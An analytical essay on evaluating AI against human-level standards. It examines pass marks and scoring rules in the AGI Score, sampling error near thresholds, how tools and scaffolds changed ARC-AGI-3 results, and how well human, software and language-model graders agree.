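Hendrycks and colleagues mostly give their pass marks without a derivation. A few have a human figure attached, such as the 86% for deduction, but nearly all the other benchmark marks are round numbers between 80% and 95%. On the MATH benchmark, a system needs more than 90% in algebra but more than 95% in geometry, and they don't explain the difference. They probably chose these numbers by informed judgment, as a panel would, but a reader can't tell how many of them took part, whether they disagreed, or what borderline person they had in mind.

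An Angoff panel could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Fifteen judges could estimate how a person who only just counts as a well-educated adult would do on a sample of the geometry questions. Where real adults can take the test, their scores would be better evidence than the judges' estimates, but the panel could still help decide which point in the adults' range of scores is good enough. For abilities without separate questions, such as a natural-sounding voice, the judges could sort recordings from various systems and people into acceptable and unacceptable.

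The marks also differ in what a score can establish:

| What the score establishes | Examples | Points in the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|
| Failing rules out credit ("necessary" or "must") | Planning: at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, Natural Plan and PlanBench BlocksWorld. Common sense: over 85% on PIQA and over 80% on a set of moral judgments | 24 |
| Passing earns credit, subject to checks for memorization and robustness ("sufficient") | AP exams, algebra, geometry, deduction | 19 |
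| Passing is evidence for credit ("suggests") | Reading long documents: over 55% on LongBench v2 | 2 |
| Credit depends on a comparison with people, without a fixed test score | Speed, most of fluency, induction | 19 |
| No number | Calculus, probability, voice, image generation, most of long-term memory storage | 36 |

(The points are approximate because some entries mix several kinds of test.)

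A system that gets 85% on Natural Plan can't earn the planning point. Getting 95% on both benchmarks doesn't guarantee the point either, because the paper gives no sufficient test for planning, so the evaluator has to look for other evidence. One of the paper's examples is a 14-day trip through three European cities, where the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The evaluator could try a very different problem, such as scheduling house repairs so that the plumber finishes before the tiler starts. GPT-5 received the planning point, but the paper doesn't say whether it passed anything beyond the two benchmarks.

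Many evaluators will probably credit a system with an ability as soon as it passes the necessary tests. That saves work, but it treats passing those tests as sufficient, so a system that has mastered only the benchmark can also get credit.

The wording also affects which mistakes an outsider can prove. If an evaluator gives a system the planning point and someone else shows that it scores only 70% on Natural Plan, the rating breaks the scheme's own rule. If the evaluator refuses the point to a system that passed both tests, nobody can prove the refusal wrong. When a test is sufficient for a point, an outsider can challenge a refusal by showing that the system passed, but can't prove an award wrong by showing that it failed. The 36 points without a number are the hardest to challenge, whether the evaluator gives or refuses them.

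The pass mark for LongBench v2 is harder to interpret. A score of 56% "suggests proficiency", but the paper doesn't specify how much more evidence an evaluator needs, or whether a system that scores 54% could still qualify. According to the paper, the system should also have a hallucination rate below 1% on another test, since a good reader has to notice when a document doesn't contain the answer.

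### How do passes become points?

After deciding what a system has passed, the evaluator converts the passes into points. Hendrycks and colleagues use different rules for different parts:

| Part | Credit |
|---|---|
| Science (three subjects) | 1 point for one subject, 2 for two or more |
| Each area of mathematics | 1 point for rudimentary skill, 2 for proficiency |
| Induction, separately for puzzles in words and in pictures | 0 below the 50th human percentile, 1 from the 50th, 2 from the 90th |
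| Visual perception (five tasks) | 2 points for one task, 4 for all five |
| Visual reasoning (five benchmarks) | 2 points if the system is proficient at everything, otherwise 0 |

The science rule lets a system choose its best subjects. This seems fair for general knowledge, since an educated person may know physics and biology but little chemistry. The visual reasoning rule is conjunctive, so a system has to pass every part to get any credit. The argument for this is that a strength in one part shouldn't hide a failure in another. For example, a system that reads charts perfectly but can't tell the time from a clock hasn't mastered visual reasoning in general.

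These rules discard much information. GPT-5's 2 of 4 points for perception could mean it was proficient at one of the five tasks or at four. Its 2 of 4 points for induction could be 2 + 0 or 1 + 1.

The induction bands can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A is at the 89th percentile on both forms, while system B is at the 90th on the verbal form and the 50th on the picture form. A gets 1 + 1 = 2 points and B gets 2 + 1 = 3, although B is only 1 percentile point ahead on the verbal form and is 39 behind on the picture form.

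### What happens close to the mark?

Test scores vary by chance, and this matters most near a pass mark. Suppose a system would answer 82% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and the evaluator tests it on a random 100 of them. Its score will usually be a few points above or below 82, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 3.8 questions

If the mark is "above 80%" on a 100-question test, the system needs at least 81 correct answers. It will get them only about 65% of the time, so it fails about one test in three even though it deserves to pass. Two evaluators who each drew their own 100 questions would reach the same verdict only about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²).

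A conjunctive rule makes this worse. For visual reasoning, the system must score above 80% on all five benchmarks. If each had 100 questions and the system's true accuracy was 82% on every one, its chance of passing all five would be

0.65⁵ ≈ 12%

So a system that is good enough on every test would usually get no points. To have about a 90% chance of the two points, it would need a true accuracy of about 88%, well above the stated mark of 80%.

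Rules that count only a system's best results make passing easier. With the same 65% chance on each test, a system would pass at least two of three tests 72% of the time and at least one of five over 99% of the time. Such rules also help systems whose true accuracy is below the pass mark. A system with a true accuracy of 78% has about a 28% chance of scoring above 80% on one test, but about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in five tests.

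Longer tests help. With 1,000 questions in each benchmark, the system with a true accuracy of 82% would pass a single benchmark about 94% of the time and all five about 75% of the time. Evaluators can also add a category for results that are too close to call. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80%, they could count 87 or more correct answers as a clear pass and 72 or fewer as a clear fail. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would get a clear pass or a clear fail less than 10% of the time. But many systems would get no verdict until someone tested them on more questions.

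All these figures assume that the only error comes from the choice of questions. Wrong answer keys or random variation in the model's answers would add more error.

### Should credit come in steps?

Giving points in steps makes results easy to understand. A reader who sees that GPT-5 has 2 of 2 points for deduction knows it has reached the standard, even without knowing what a good LogiQA score is. Steps also keep the points for each part capped, so going from 95% to 99% on a test earns no extra points.

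Giving credit in steps hides progress below the mark and exaggerates small differences around it. On the five visual reasoning benchmarks, a model that scores 79% on each gets the same zero as one that scores 30%, while a model that scores 81% on each gets both points. GPT-4's zero for deduction could mean that it was guessing or that it fell just short of 86%.

Steps can also make gradual improvement look sudden. As a system's true accuracy on the five benchmarks rises from 78% to 88%, its chance of getting the two points goes from under 1% to over 90% (again with 100 questions each). The same thing happens within a single task if an answer counts only when every part is right:

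| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues started a debate by arguing that harsh scoring of this kind explained apparent jumps in language models' abilities. The arithmetic partly supports them. But a user who needs all ten steps right would notice a big difference between the first and last rows, even if each step improved gradually. Some jumps may also be real, for instance if a model learns a new method that suddenly makes most of the steps easy. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by also scoring each step separately. If those scores rise smoothly, the jump came from the scoring rule.

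A capped continuous score would keep the main advantage of steps. For a test worth 2 points, the evaluator could use

credit = 2 × (score − guessing rate) / (pass mark − guessing rate)

and limit the result to between 0 and 2. With a guessing rate of 25% and a pass mark of 80%, a score of 52.5% earns 1 point, 79% earns 1.96, and anything from 80% upwards earns 2. A chance difference of four percentage points below the mark would change the credit by about 0.15 points, but under the present rule it can change it by 2.

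Partial credit may give too favourable an impression. A system that reads half of all clocks correctly gets half a point, but it is no use to someone who needs to know the time. The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the five benchmarks. If they average them, a system that scores zero on clocks but passes the other four gets 1.6 of 2 points, which is what the conjunctive rule was meant to prevent. If they use the lowest of the five credits instead, this system gets zero, but its score rises as it improves on its weakest test.

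For most purposes, it would be enough to keep the steps and publish the raw scores and the number of questions next to them. A reader who thinks 80% is too lenient for visual reasoning could then apply a pass mark of 90%, and one who wants to track progress could ignore the pass marks.

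## Which tools, memory aids and scaffolds may the system use?

Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If a system can search the internet during the test, its score measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. Whether 80% is a demanding pass mark therefore depends on whether the test-taker can use a search engine.

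The search engine is part of the system's scaffold, the software around a model that manages its context, tools, memory and repeated attempts. Many researchers call this software a "harness". Evaluators have to decide which parts of it to leave on.

### The rules in the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues give rules about tools for some parts of their scheme:

| Part of the AGI Score | Points | Rule |
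|---|---|---|
| Current affairs | 1 | Search on |
| Common sense | 2 | External tools off |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Tools off |
| Textual working memory | 2 | External tools off |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | External tools off; questions come in a new session |
| Avoiding hallucination | 4 | External tools off |
| Everything else | 79 | No rule about tools |

The paper doesn't explain why it allows search for current affairs. The likely reason is that a model's training data end some time before its release, so without search it would fail on anything recent. But the point then rewards searching, as in the history test. GPT-5 earned one of the two culture points, one of which is for current affairs and the other for popular culture, but the paper doesn't say which.

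The lack of a rule for the other 79 points matters most on tasks that a tool could solve. The scheme forbids a calculator for dividing 15,267 by 721, but has no rule against giving a calculus problem to algebra software. It also has no rule on tools for visual reasoning, although OpenAI's o3 solved about five times as many of Beger and colleagues' picture puzzles with Python as without it. Two evaluators could therefore follow the scheme correctly and still give the same model different ratings.

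### Does a saved note count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues restrict tools because a system can use them to make up for a missing ability. Their examples include long context windows and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the results to the prompt. They think retrieval hides that the model can't reliably recall facts from its training and has no store of its own experiences that it can update. A web search can correct a wrong date for a battle, but it won't find what a user told the model last Tuesday. Developers can let the software search private documents too, but the researchers don't consider looking up facts a substitute for learning from experience.

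The new-session rule keeps testers from mistaking a long context window for long-term memory. In the cartoon alien task, for example, the tester has to ask for the names in a new session. The delay of 48 hours' worth of experiences wouldn't be enough on its own. Someone reading 240 words a minute for 16 hours a day would cover about 460,000 words in two days, or roughly 610,000 tokens. A context window of a million tokens could hold all of that along with the names.

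A product that saves notes between sessions is harder to score. Suppose a tester mentions a phone number on Monday, and the product saves it in a file that it loads into every new session. On Wednesday, the tester starts a new session with internet search turned off, and the product gives the right number. Internet search is the only external tool that the storage rule names. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a file of notes would also count as one, or whether GPT-5 could save notes when they gave it zero for storage.

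A good argument for giving credit is that Hendrycks and colleagues can't object to the notes just because they are an addition to the model. They suggest that a long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, and that module would be an addition too. On the other hand, a doctor would still diagnose amnesia in a person who could look up the phone number in a diary.

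A product's notes contain only what it selected to record, so an evaluator could test it on details it may have left out. For example, the evaluator could show it a film and ask two days later about something that seemed unimportant, such as the colour of someone's coat. Recognizing voices is another good test, because a note like "deep voice, speaks slowly" would rarely be enough to identify a speaker, though a saved recording might be. The evaluator could then delete the notes and repeat the test with new material and note-saving turned off. If the product remembers 90% of phone numbers with notes and none without, the report should give both figures.

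The choice of rule could greatly change the total score. If search brought GPT-5's hallucination rate below 5% and saved notes let it pass every storage test, its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 71%.

### The case for rating the whole system

Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should rate the whole system, including any built-in tools. Their argument has four premises:

1. Modern AI systems are more than a model. They have instructions and tools, can act on their surroundings, and may be able to call other AI systems.
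2. Developers often don't disclose how the parts work, and the parts may not be easy to separate, so testing the model alone will become increasingly impractical.
3. Results for the model alone don't represent how the system performs once people use it with the other parts.
4. Human brains also consist of connected systems with different functions.

The point about disclosure is right for outsiders, who can't see everything a company's server does with their question. But they can often turn off web search, and the company can test its own model with a minimal scaffold. Whether results for the model alone are informative depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a product wants to know how the whole product performs, but a researcher studying whether a new training method improves recall needs a test without search.

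The comparison with the brain seems the weakest premise, because people can't swap their memory systems for better ones the way a developer can replace a model's scaffold in an afternoon. Burnell and colleagues admit that a drawback of their approach is that the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

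Since the human sample would get the same tools, everyone in the history test would then have a search engine. A system at the 80th percentile would be better than 80% of the sample at looking up history. The comparison would be fair, but it wouldn't measure memory. The researchers call these issues "thorny" and want evaluators to consider them separately for each test.

Giving a person and an AI system the same tools doesn't guarantee equal conditions. A person playing an unfamiliar game can usually remember what they were thinking a minute ago without a tool, but a language model can't if its scaffold deletes its reasoning after every move.

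### One model with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the choice of tools, memory aids and scaffolds can matter. It is a set of unfamiliar games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their adaptation test as related to ARC-AGI-3.

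ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra run with two scaffolds in September 2026. The Standard scaffold gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses context features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

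| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

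Astra's best score was 99.9% with the Adapter and 62.7% with the other scaffold. At the same reasoning effort, its score was higher with the Adapter by 36 points (max) to about 80 (low), and its runs cost less. With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. An evaluator could therefore place the same model above or below the human level in these games, depending on the scaffold.

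Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold, which is still a very large improvement.

### Where the extra points come from

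OpenAI had complained about the Standard scaffold in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products.

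To separate the effects of the settings, Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The gap between ARC Prize's two scaffolds was 63 points, and two intermediate versions closed part of it:

| What happens to old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning preserved | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 0% |
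| Summarized | No | No | 43% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 100% |

Summaries and notes together closed most of the gap, so this model mostly did not need its old reasoning if it could write down the important points. The shares are rough estimates because they come from one run per game with each scaffold.

In a more controlled test, Lencevicius gave models a fact they would later need to choose the right option out of ten. With the full history, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold dropped old turns, it was right in only 15, slightly below chance. When the scaffold dropped old turns but let the model look the fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200. An evaluator who saw only the 15 correct answers might conclude that the model had a poor memory, even though the scaffold had deleted the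 fact.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that models with million-token context windows did about equally well whether compaction started early or late. But removing old reasoning and having a smaller model write the summaries lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research, and made no difference to others. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a question-answering benchmark with a tight context limit rose from 21% to 56% when it managed its own context.

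An evaluator therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adding the same number of points to every model's score. Even when every model gets the same scaffold, it can suit some better than others. OpenAI, for example, trains its models with their earlier reasoning preserved, so their scores may drop more than other models' scores when a scaffold removes that reasoning.

ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold as a consistent way to compare companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Standard scaffold is reasonable for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people also keep their earlier thoughts. Neither scaffold matches the human test exactly. For instance, the Standard scaffold lets a model keep written notes, but the human testers had no scratch pad.

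### Which rule should a scheme use?

There are four main options:

| Rule | What the history test measures | Main use | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Recall of facts from training | Comparing models or training methods | Outsiders may be unable to isolate the model |
| Built-in parts only | Recall, search or both, depending on the product | Choosing a product | The developer can change the parts at any time |
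| Any tool | The best result with any available software | Estimating what is possible | The score includes the work of whoever built the scaffold |
| A separate rating for each condition | Recall and search, each with its own score | Most purposes | Much more testing |

The any-tool rule makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

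A scaffold's designers can also build their own strategies into it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The vendor's claim about its own software is unverified. Even if it is correct, only tests on unfamiliar games would show whether the software helps in general or only with the benchmark's games.

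Where a tool could replace the ability being tested, the best option is to rate the system separately with and without it. The evaluator would report history scores with and without search, and long-term storage scores with and without saved notes. This requires more human testing, because people would also have to take the history test with and without a search engine. Many abilities need only one condition. For example, a search engine would probably not help a system judge which of two musical notes is higher.

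For the condition without tools, a sensible rule is to remove any aid that substitutes for the ability being tested and keep those that provide something people have anyway. An evaluator would turn off the calculator when testing arithmetic and the search engine when testing history. In a reasoning test, the system would keep its earlier reasoning, because human test-takers remember theirs.

### Reasoning effort and computing budget

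A rating should also state the reasoning setting, because Astra's score with the Standard scaffold ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort. More reasoning didn't always help, since the model did better with none than with low effort. With the Adapter, scores varied by only about three points, but they were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

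Evaluators can set the budget in tokens, money or time, and the choice can change which scaffold looks more efficient. In Lencevicius's test, dropping old turns reduced GPT-6 Luna's token use by 10–16% but made the episodes about three to four times as expensive. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed and stored. When the scaffold drops the start of a conversation, the stored version no longer matches, so the provider charges full price for much of the remaining text.

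Under ARC Prize's policy, tools are off unless ARC Prize declares them in its public configuration files. It doesn't allow web search in its own tests because a search could leak the private games. It often tests a model at several reasoning levels and calculates costs from retail prices. The policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, although all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more.

Hendrycks and colleagues report GPT-5's reasoning mode but do not report a computing budget. One line next to each rating would be enough to state the conditions. For Astra's best result, the line could read "99.9%, Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort, no code or web search, one run, about $18,800".

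## Who judges open-ended answers, and how well do judges agree?

A computer can score ARC-AGI-3 by counting actions. An essay on remote work can't be scored that way, so a person or a program has to decide how good it is. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues includes many tasks of this kind:

| Task in the AGI Score | Points | What the grader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sentence, a paragraph and an essay | 3 | Clarity, organization and sentence structure |
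| Listing uses for a pencil, rephrasing an idea, finding several solutions to a problem, drawing designs | 4 | Which answers count, and how original they are |
| Recalling a story, a film or past conversations | 3 | Whether the gist is right |
| Repeating a sentence in a deeper voice, finishing a sketch | 2 | Whether the result is what the tester asked for |
| Generating images and short videos | 3 | Whether they show the right thing convincingly |
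| Speaking and holding a conversation | 3 | Whether the voice sounds natural and the conversation flows |
| Captioning pictures and video clips | Part of 4 | Whether the caption describes the main content |

These parts carry 18 points, not counting the captions. The researchers expect people to do the grading but report no study of how well graders agree.

GPT-5, for example, received 2 of the 3 points for voice. Natural speech is worth 2 points and natural conversation 1, so unless the graders gave partial credit, they judged its speech natural but not its conversation. A grader who found the same speech robotic would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 55%. The scheme has no procedure for resolving such a disagreement.

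### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that two graders judge the same way. Suppose graders A and B each mark the same 100 answers as a pass or a fail:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, so percent agreement is 85%. But both pass most of the answers, so they would agree most of the time even if they handed out the same number of passes at random. Both would pass an answer with a probability of 0.88 × 0.87, and both would fail it with a probability of 0.12 × 0.13, so the probability that they agree by chance is 78.12%.

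Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get beyond this chance level, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The value is low because A and B often disagree about which answers fail. B failed only 5 of the 12 answers that A failed.

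If about half the answers had deserved to pass, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70. Kappas from two sets of answers are therefore hard to compare unless the pass rates are similar. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With these 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.6.

A low kappa doesn't always make a rating unreliable. Judge A passed 88% of the answers and judge B passed 87%, so their overall scores for the system are almost identical. Their disagreement over individual answers matters more when someone wants to know which answers were bad, or when the scheme gives credit for a single essay or conversation.

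### Agreement on scores

Essays usually get a score instead of a pass or fail, and a difference of three points is worse than a difference of one. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account by squaring the differences:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same essay / average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose a person gives three essays 3, 4 and 5 points, while a program gives them 4, 5 and 6. The average squared difference is 1. If the program's scores were matched with the person's at random, the average would be about 2.33. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/2.33, or about 0.57. The correlation is 1.0, although the graders never gave an essay the same score. At a pass mark of 4, the person would fail one essay and the program would pass all three.

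The intraclass correlation works with any number of graders. In its usual form for agreement, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

intraclass correlation = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + remaining variance)

Grader variance is high when some graders are stricter than others. The remainder includes cases where one grader likes a particular essay more than the other graders do. If the essay variance, grader variance and remainder are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the intraclass correlation for one grader's score is 0.6. Averaging two graders' scores halves the last two variances and raises the correlation to 0.75. Some researchers use a version that leaves out grader variance. This is fine for ranking essays but ignores differences in strictness, which matter at a pass mark.

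### How trained people score open answers

The essay task in the AGI Score comes from the GRE, and its pass mark is 4 out of 6. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the guide that the exam's trained raters use. An essay that scores 4 takes a clear position and supports it with relevant reasons or examples. One that scores 3 may be vague or rely largely on unsupported claims. The guide doesn't define exactly when a weak example stops counting as support, so two careful raters can disagree on whether a borderline essay passes.

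Psychologists often assess creative work with Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique. Several people who know the field rate the work independently, without a shared rubric, and researchers then check whether the ratings agree. When the task is to list ideas, such as uses for a pencil, researchers can also count an idea as original if few people in a sample gave it.

Counting rare ideas is more objective, but it can mislead when the test-taker is a language model. The model may give the same idea every time it is asked, even if few people would think of it. There is some evidence of such repetition in essays, since Zhong and colleagues found that essays by the same model on the same prompt generally shared more wording than essays by different people. An evaluator could run the model many times and report both how rare its ideas are among people and how much they vary between runs.

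Many subtests in individual intelligence tests are easier to score, since a child either repeats a string of digits correctly or doesn't. For questions such as defining a word, the Wechsler manuals list sample answers worth 2, 1 or 0 points, and the examiner looks for the closest match. Children usually give short answers, but a language model may give five definitions, four of them right, and the samples were not written for that. Evaluators who borrow such a test need an extra rule, such as counting only the first definition.

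### The same essays, scored by people and by software

Zhong and colleagues had ten language models write 100 essays on each of two GRE prompts, 2,000 essays in all. Expert GRE raters scored them without knowing that some of the essays came from AI. The researchers also scored every essay with e-rater, the software that the GRE uses alongside its human raters. These are the results for five of the models:

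| Model | Average, people | Average, e-rater | Share scoring 4 or more, people | Share scoring 4 or more, e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 79.5% | 100% |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 75.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 1.5% | 78.5% |

The e-rater software gave every model a higher average than the human raters did. All ten models averaged above 4 with e-rater, but four averaged below 4 with human raters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this research for their essay test, but their rule doesn't specify whether a person or a program should do the scoring. The old Llama model would get full marks for writing if e-rater scored its essays, but would fail by more than two points if people did.

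People and e-rater still ranked the models almost identically, differing only in which of the top two came first. E-rater would have been an excellent substitute for people in ranking the models, but a poor one in judging whether they met a pass mark.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to how e-rater works. Its developers calibrated it on essays written by people, and it matches the scores of such essays well. The features the researchers list include grammatical errors, the number and length of the essay's sections, and average word length. People who make few errors often argue well too, so these features help predict how well a human essay is argued. The models made few errors even when their essays had little substance. The researchers don't test this explanation by changing the essays, but it fits the pattern well.

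The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The result is still a reason not to assume that a grader that works for people's answers will work for a machine's.

Agreement between two scoring programs can't rule out that both overrate fluent but empty writing. *ArguGPT* (2023) compared two automated scoring systems, YouDao and Pigai, on 480 essays by six GPT models. Their scores correlated at 0.76 for single essays and at 0.95 when averaged by model. The second correlation is higher because averaging cancels many of the errors on single essays. If both programs overrated empty writing, that error would remain in the averages, and the correlation would not reveal it.

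### Language models as graders

A language model can read a rubric and explain its score, so it might detect an empty argument that e-rater misses. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies, published or posted up to August 2025, in which such models graded essays. Most of the essays came from students, and the most common graders were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

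Weighted kappa between model and human scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Many values were below 0.70, which the reviewers cite as the preferred level for automated scoring. They also cite a common scale on which 0.41–0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61–0.80 is good. Some studies reported only correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Correlations can be high even when the scores differ, as the example of the three essays shows.

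Much of this variation occurred within single studies. In one, weighted kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Readers therefore can't judge the grading if they are told only that "GPT-4 graded the essays." An evaluator should publish the exact instructions and test the grader on a sample of the answers it will grade.

The published values may also be too high, because some studies report only their best result. If a researcher tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same essays and reports the highest kappa, part of that kappa is luck. The usual remedy is to choose the instructions using one set of essays and measure agreement on another.

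However, disagreement between a model and a person doesn't always mean the model graded badly. Li and colleagues point out that human raters also disagree with one another. If two people's scores correlate at 0.6, even a grader that exactly reproduced the average score of a very large panel would correlate with either person at only about √0.6, or 0.77. A model could then agree with each person better than the two people agree with each other. Evaluators should therefore report the agreement between people alongside the agreement between people and the model.

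Even high agreement on average can hide a bias that matters for comparing systems. Three biases are a particular concern, and an evaluator can test for each:

1. Length: the grader may prefer longer answers. The evaluator can pad some answers with repetition and see whether their scores rise.
2. Position: when choosing the better of two answers, the grader may favour the one it reads first. The evaluator can show every pair in both orders.
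3. Own output: the grader may favour answers by the same model or a close relative. The evaluator can compare its scores with those from people and from other companies' models.

Position bias is the easiest to correct. If a grader picks system X over system Y 65% of the time when X comes first but only 45% of the time when Y does, the average, 55%, is a fairer estimate of how often it prefers X. If an evaluator used only one order, the winner would depend on which system came first.

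Checking whether a model favors its own answers takes more care, because those answers may be better than a rival's. If a model gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's answers 7, but human graders give both systems 7, the extra point suggests bias. Running the same grader ten times won't remove any of these biases, because every run shares them.

People have such biases too. Zhong and colleagues note that longer essays often get higher scores in writing exams, so they checked how closely each model kept to the requested length of about 500 words. But longer essays can also be better because they develop the argument further, so an evaluator shouldn't simply subtract points for length.

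### Experts who rate AI without running a test

Some ratings are made without collecting any answers. In 2016, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked a group of computer scientists to judge whether the computers of the time could answer each question in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of reading, numeracy and problem solving with computers. The OECD concluded that only 13% of workers used these skills every day at a level clearly above that of computers.

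OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy with judgments from 2021. According to these judgments, AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The numeracy range runs from slightly better than the typical adult to close to the top tenth.

Part of the difficulty is how to combine the experts' opinions. OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*, the report on the first exercise, explores several ways of doing so. An invented panel shows how much the method can matter:

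| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI answer question 1? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can AI answer question 2? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can AI answer question 3? | No | Yes | Yes |

The same expert judgements give the AI different scores on the three questions, depending on how the organisers combine them. It scores 100% by majority vote, 67% if the organisers average the experts' totals, and zero if they require every expert to agree. Organisers should therefore choose the method in advance or report the result under each.

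The experts may also have different systems in mind. One might imagine a general chatbot, while another imagines a program that engineers spend a year building for this test. They could then give opposite answers even if they agree completely about the technology.

In the 2021 exercise, the experts expected AI to solve the entire literacy and numeracy tests by 2026. GPT-5's full marks for reading, writing and mathematics in the AGI Score fit this forecast, but they come from different tests. Giving current systems the survey's own questions would check the forecast properly.

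In June 2025, the OECD released a beta version of a broader scheme, the AI Capability Indicators, which over 50 experts developed over five years. CADE's summary, *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, lists its nine five-level scales, which include language, creativity and social interaction. Level 1 covers tasks that existing AI has largely solved, and level 5 matches human performance in real-world conditions.

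These ratings draw on both benchmark results and judgment. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists worked on linking benchmark results to the scales. But the OECD acknowledges that the advanced levels often lack adequate benchmarks. The ratings therefore depend most on judgment at the top of the scale, where people are most likely to disagree about AI.

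The first edition covers systems released up to the end of 2024 and leaves reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to the next edition. It is therefore a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The OECD (2026) has mapped the indicators to occupations to estimate which jobs are most exposed to AI, so an outdated or mistaken level can also affect those estimates.

Expert panels are useful when no good test exists, or when running one would be too expensive. Their main weakness is that outsiders can't regrade anything. A third person can read a disputed essay, but when experts disagree about what a system could do, someone has to run the system to find out.

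### How can evaluators get graders to agree?

Sample answers with agreed scores, often called anchors, give graders a shared idea of what a 3 or a 4 looks like. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, AI graders tended to agree better with people when given a detailed rubric and example essays. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about how much the examples helped. When graders are scoring AI systems, the anchors should include typical machine answers, such as a polished essay with no real argument.

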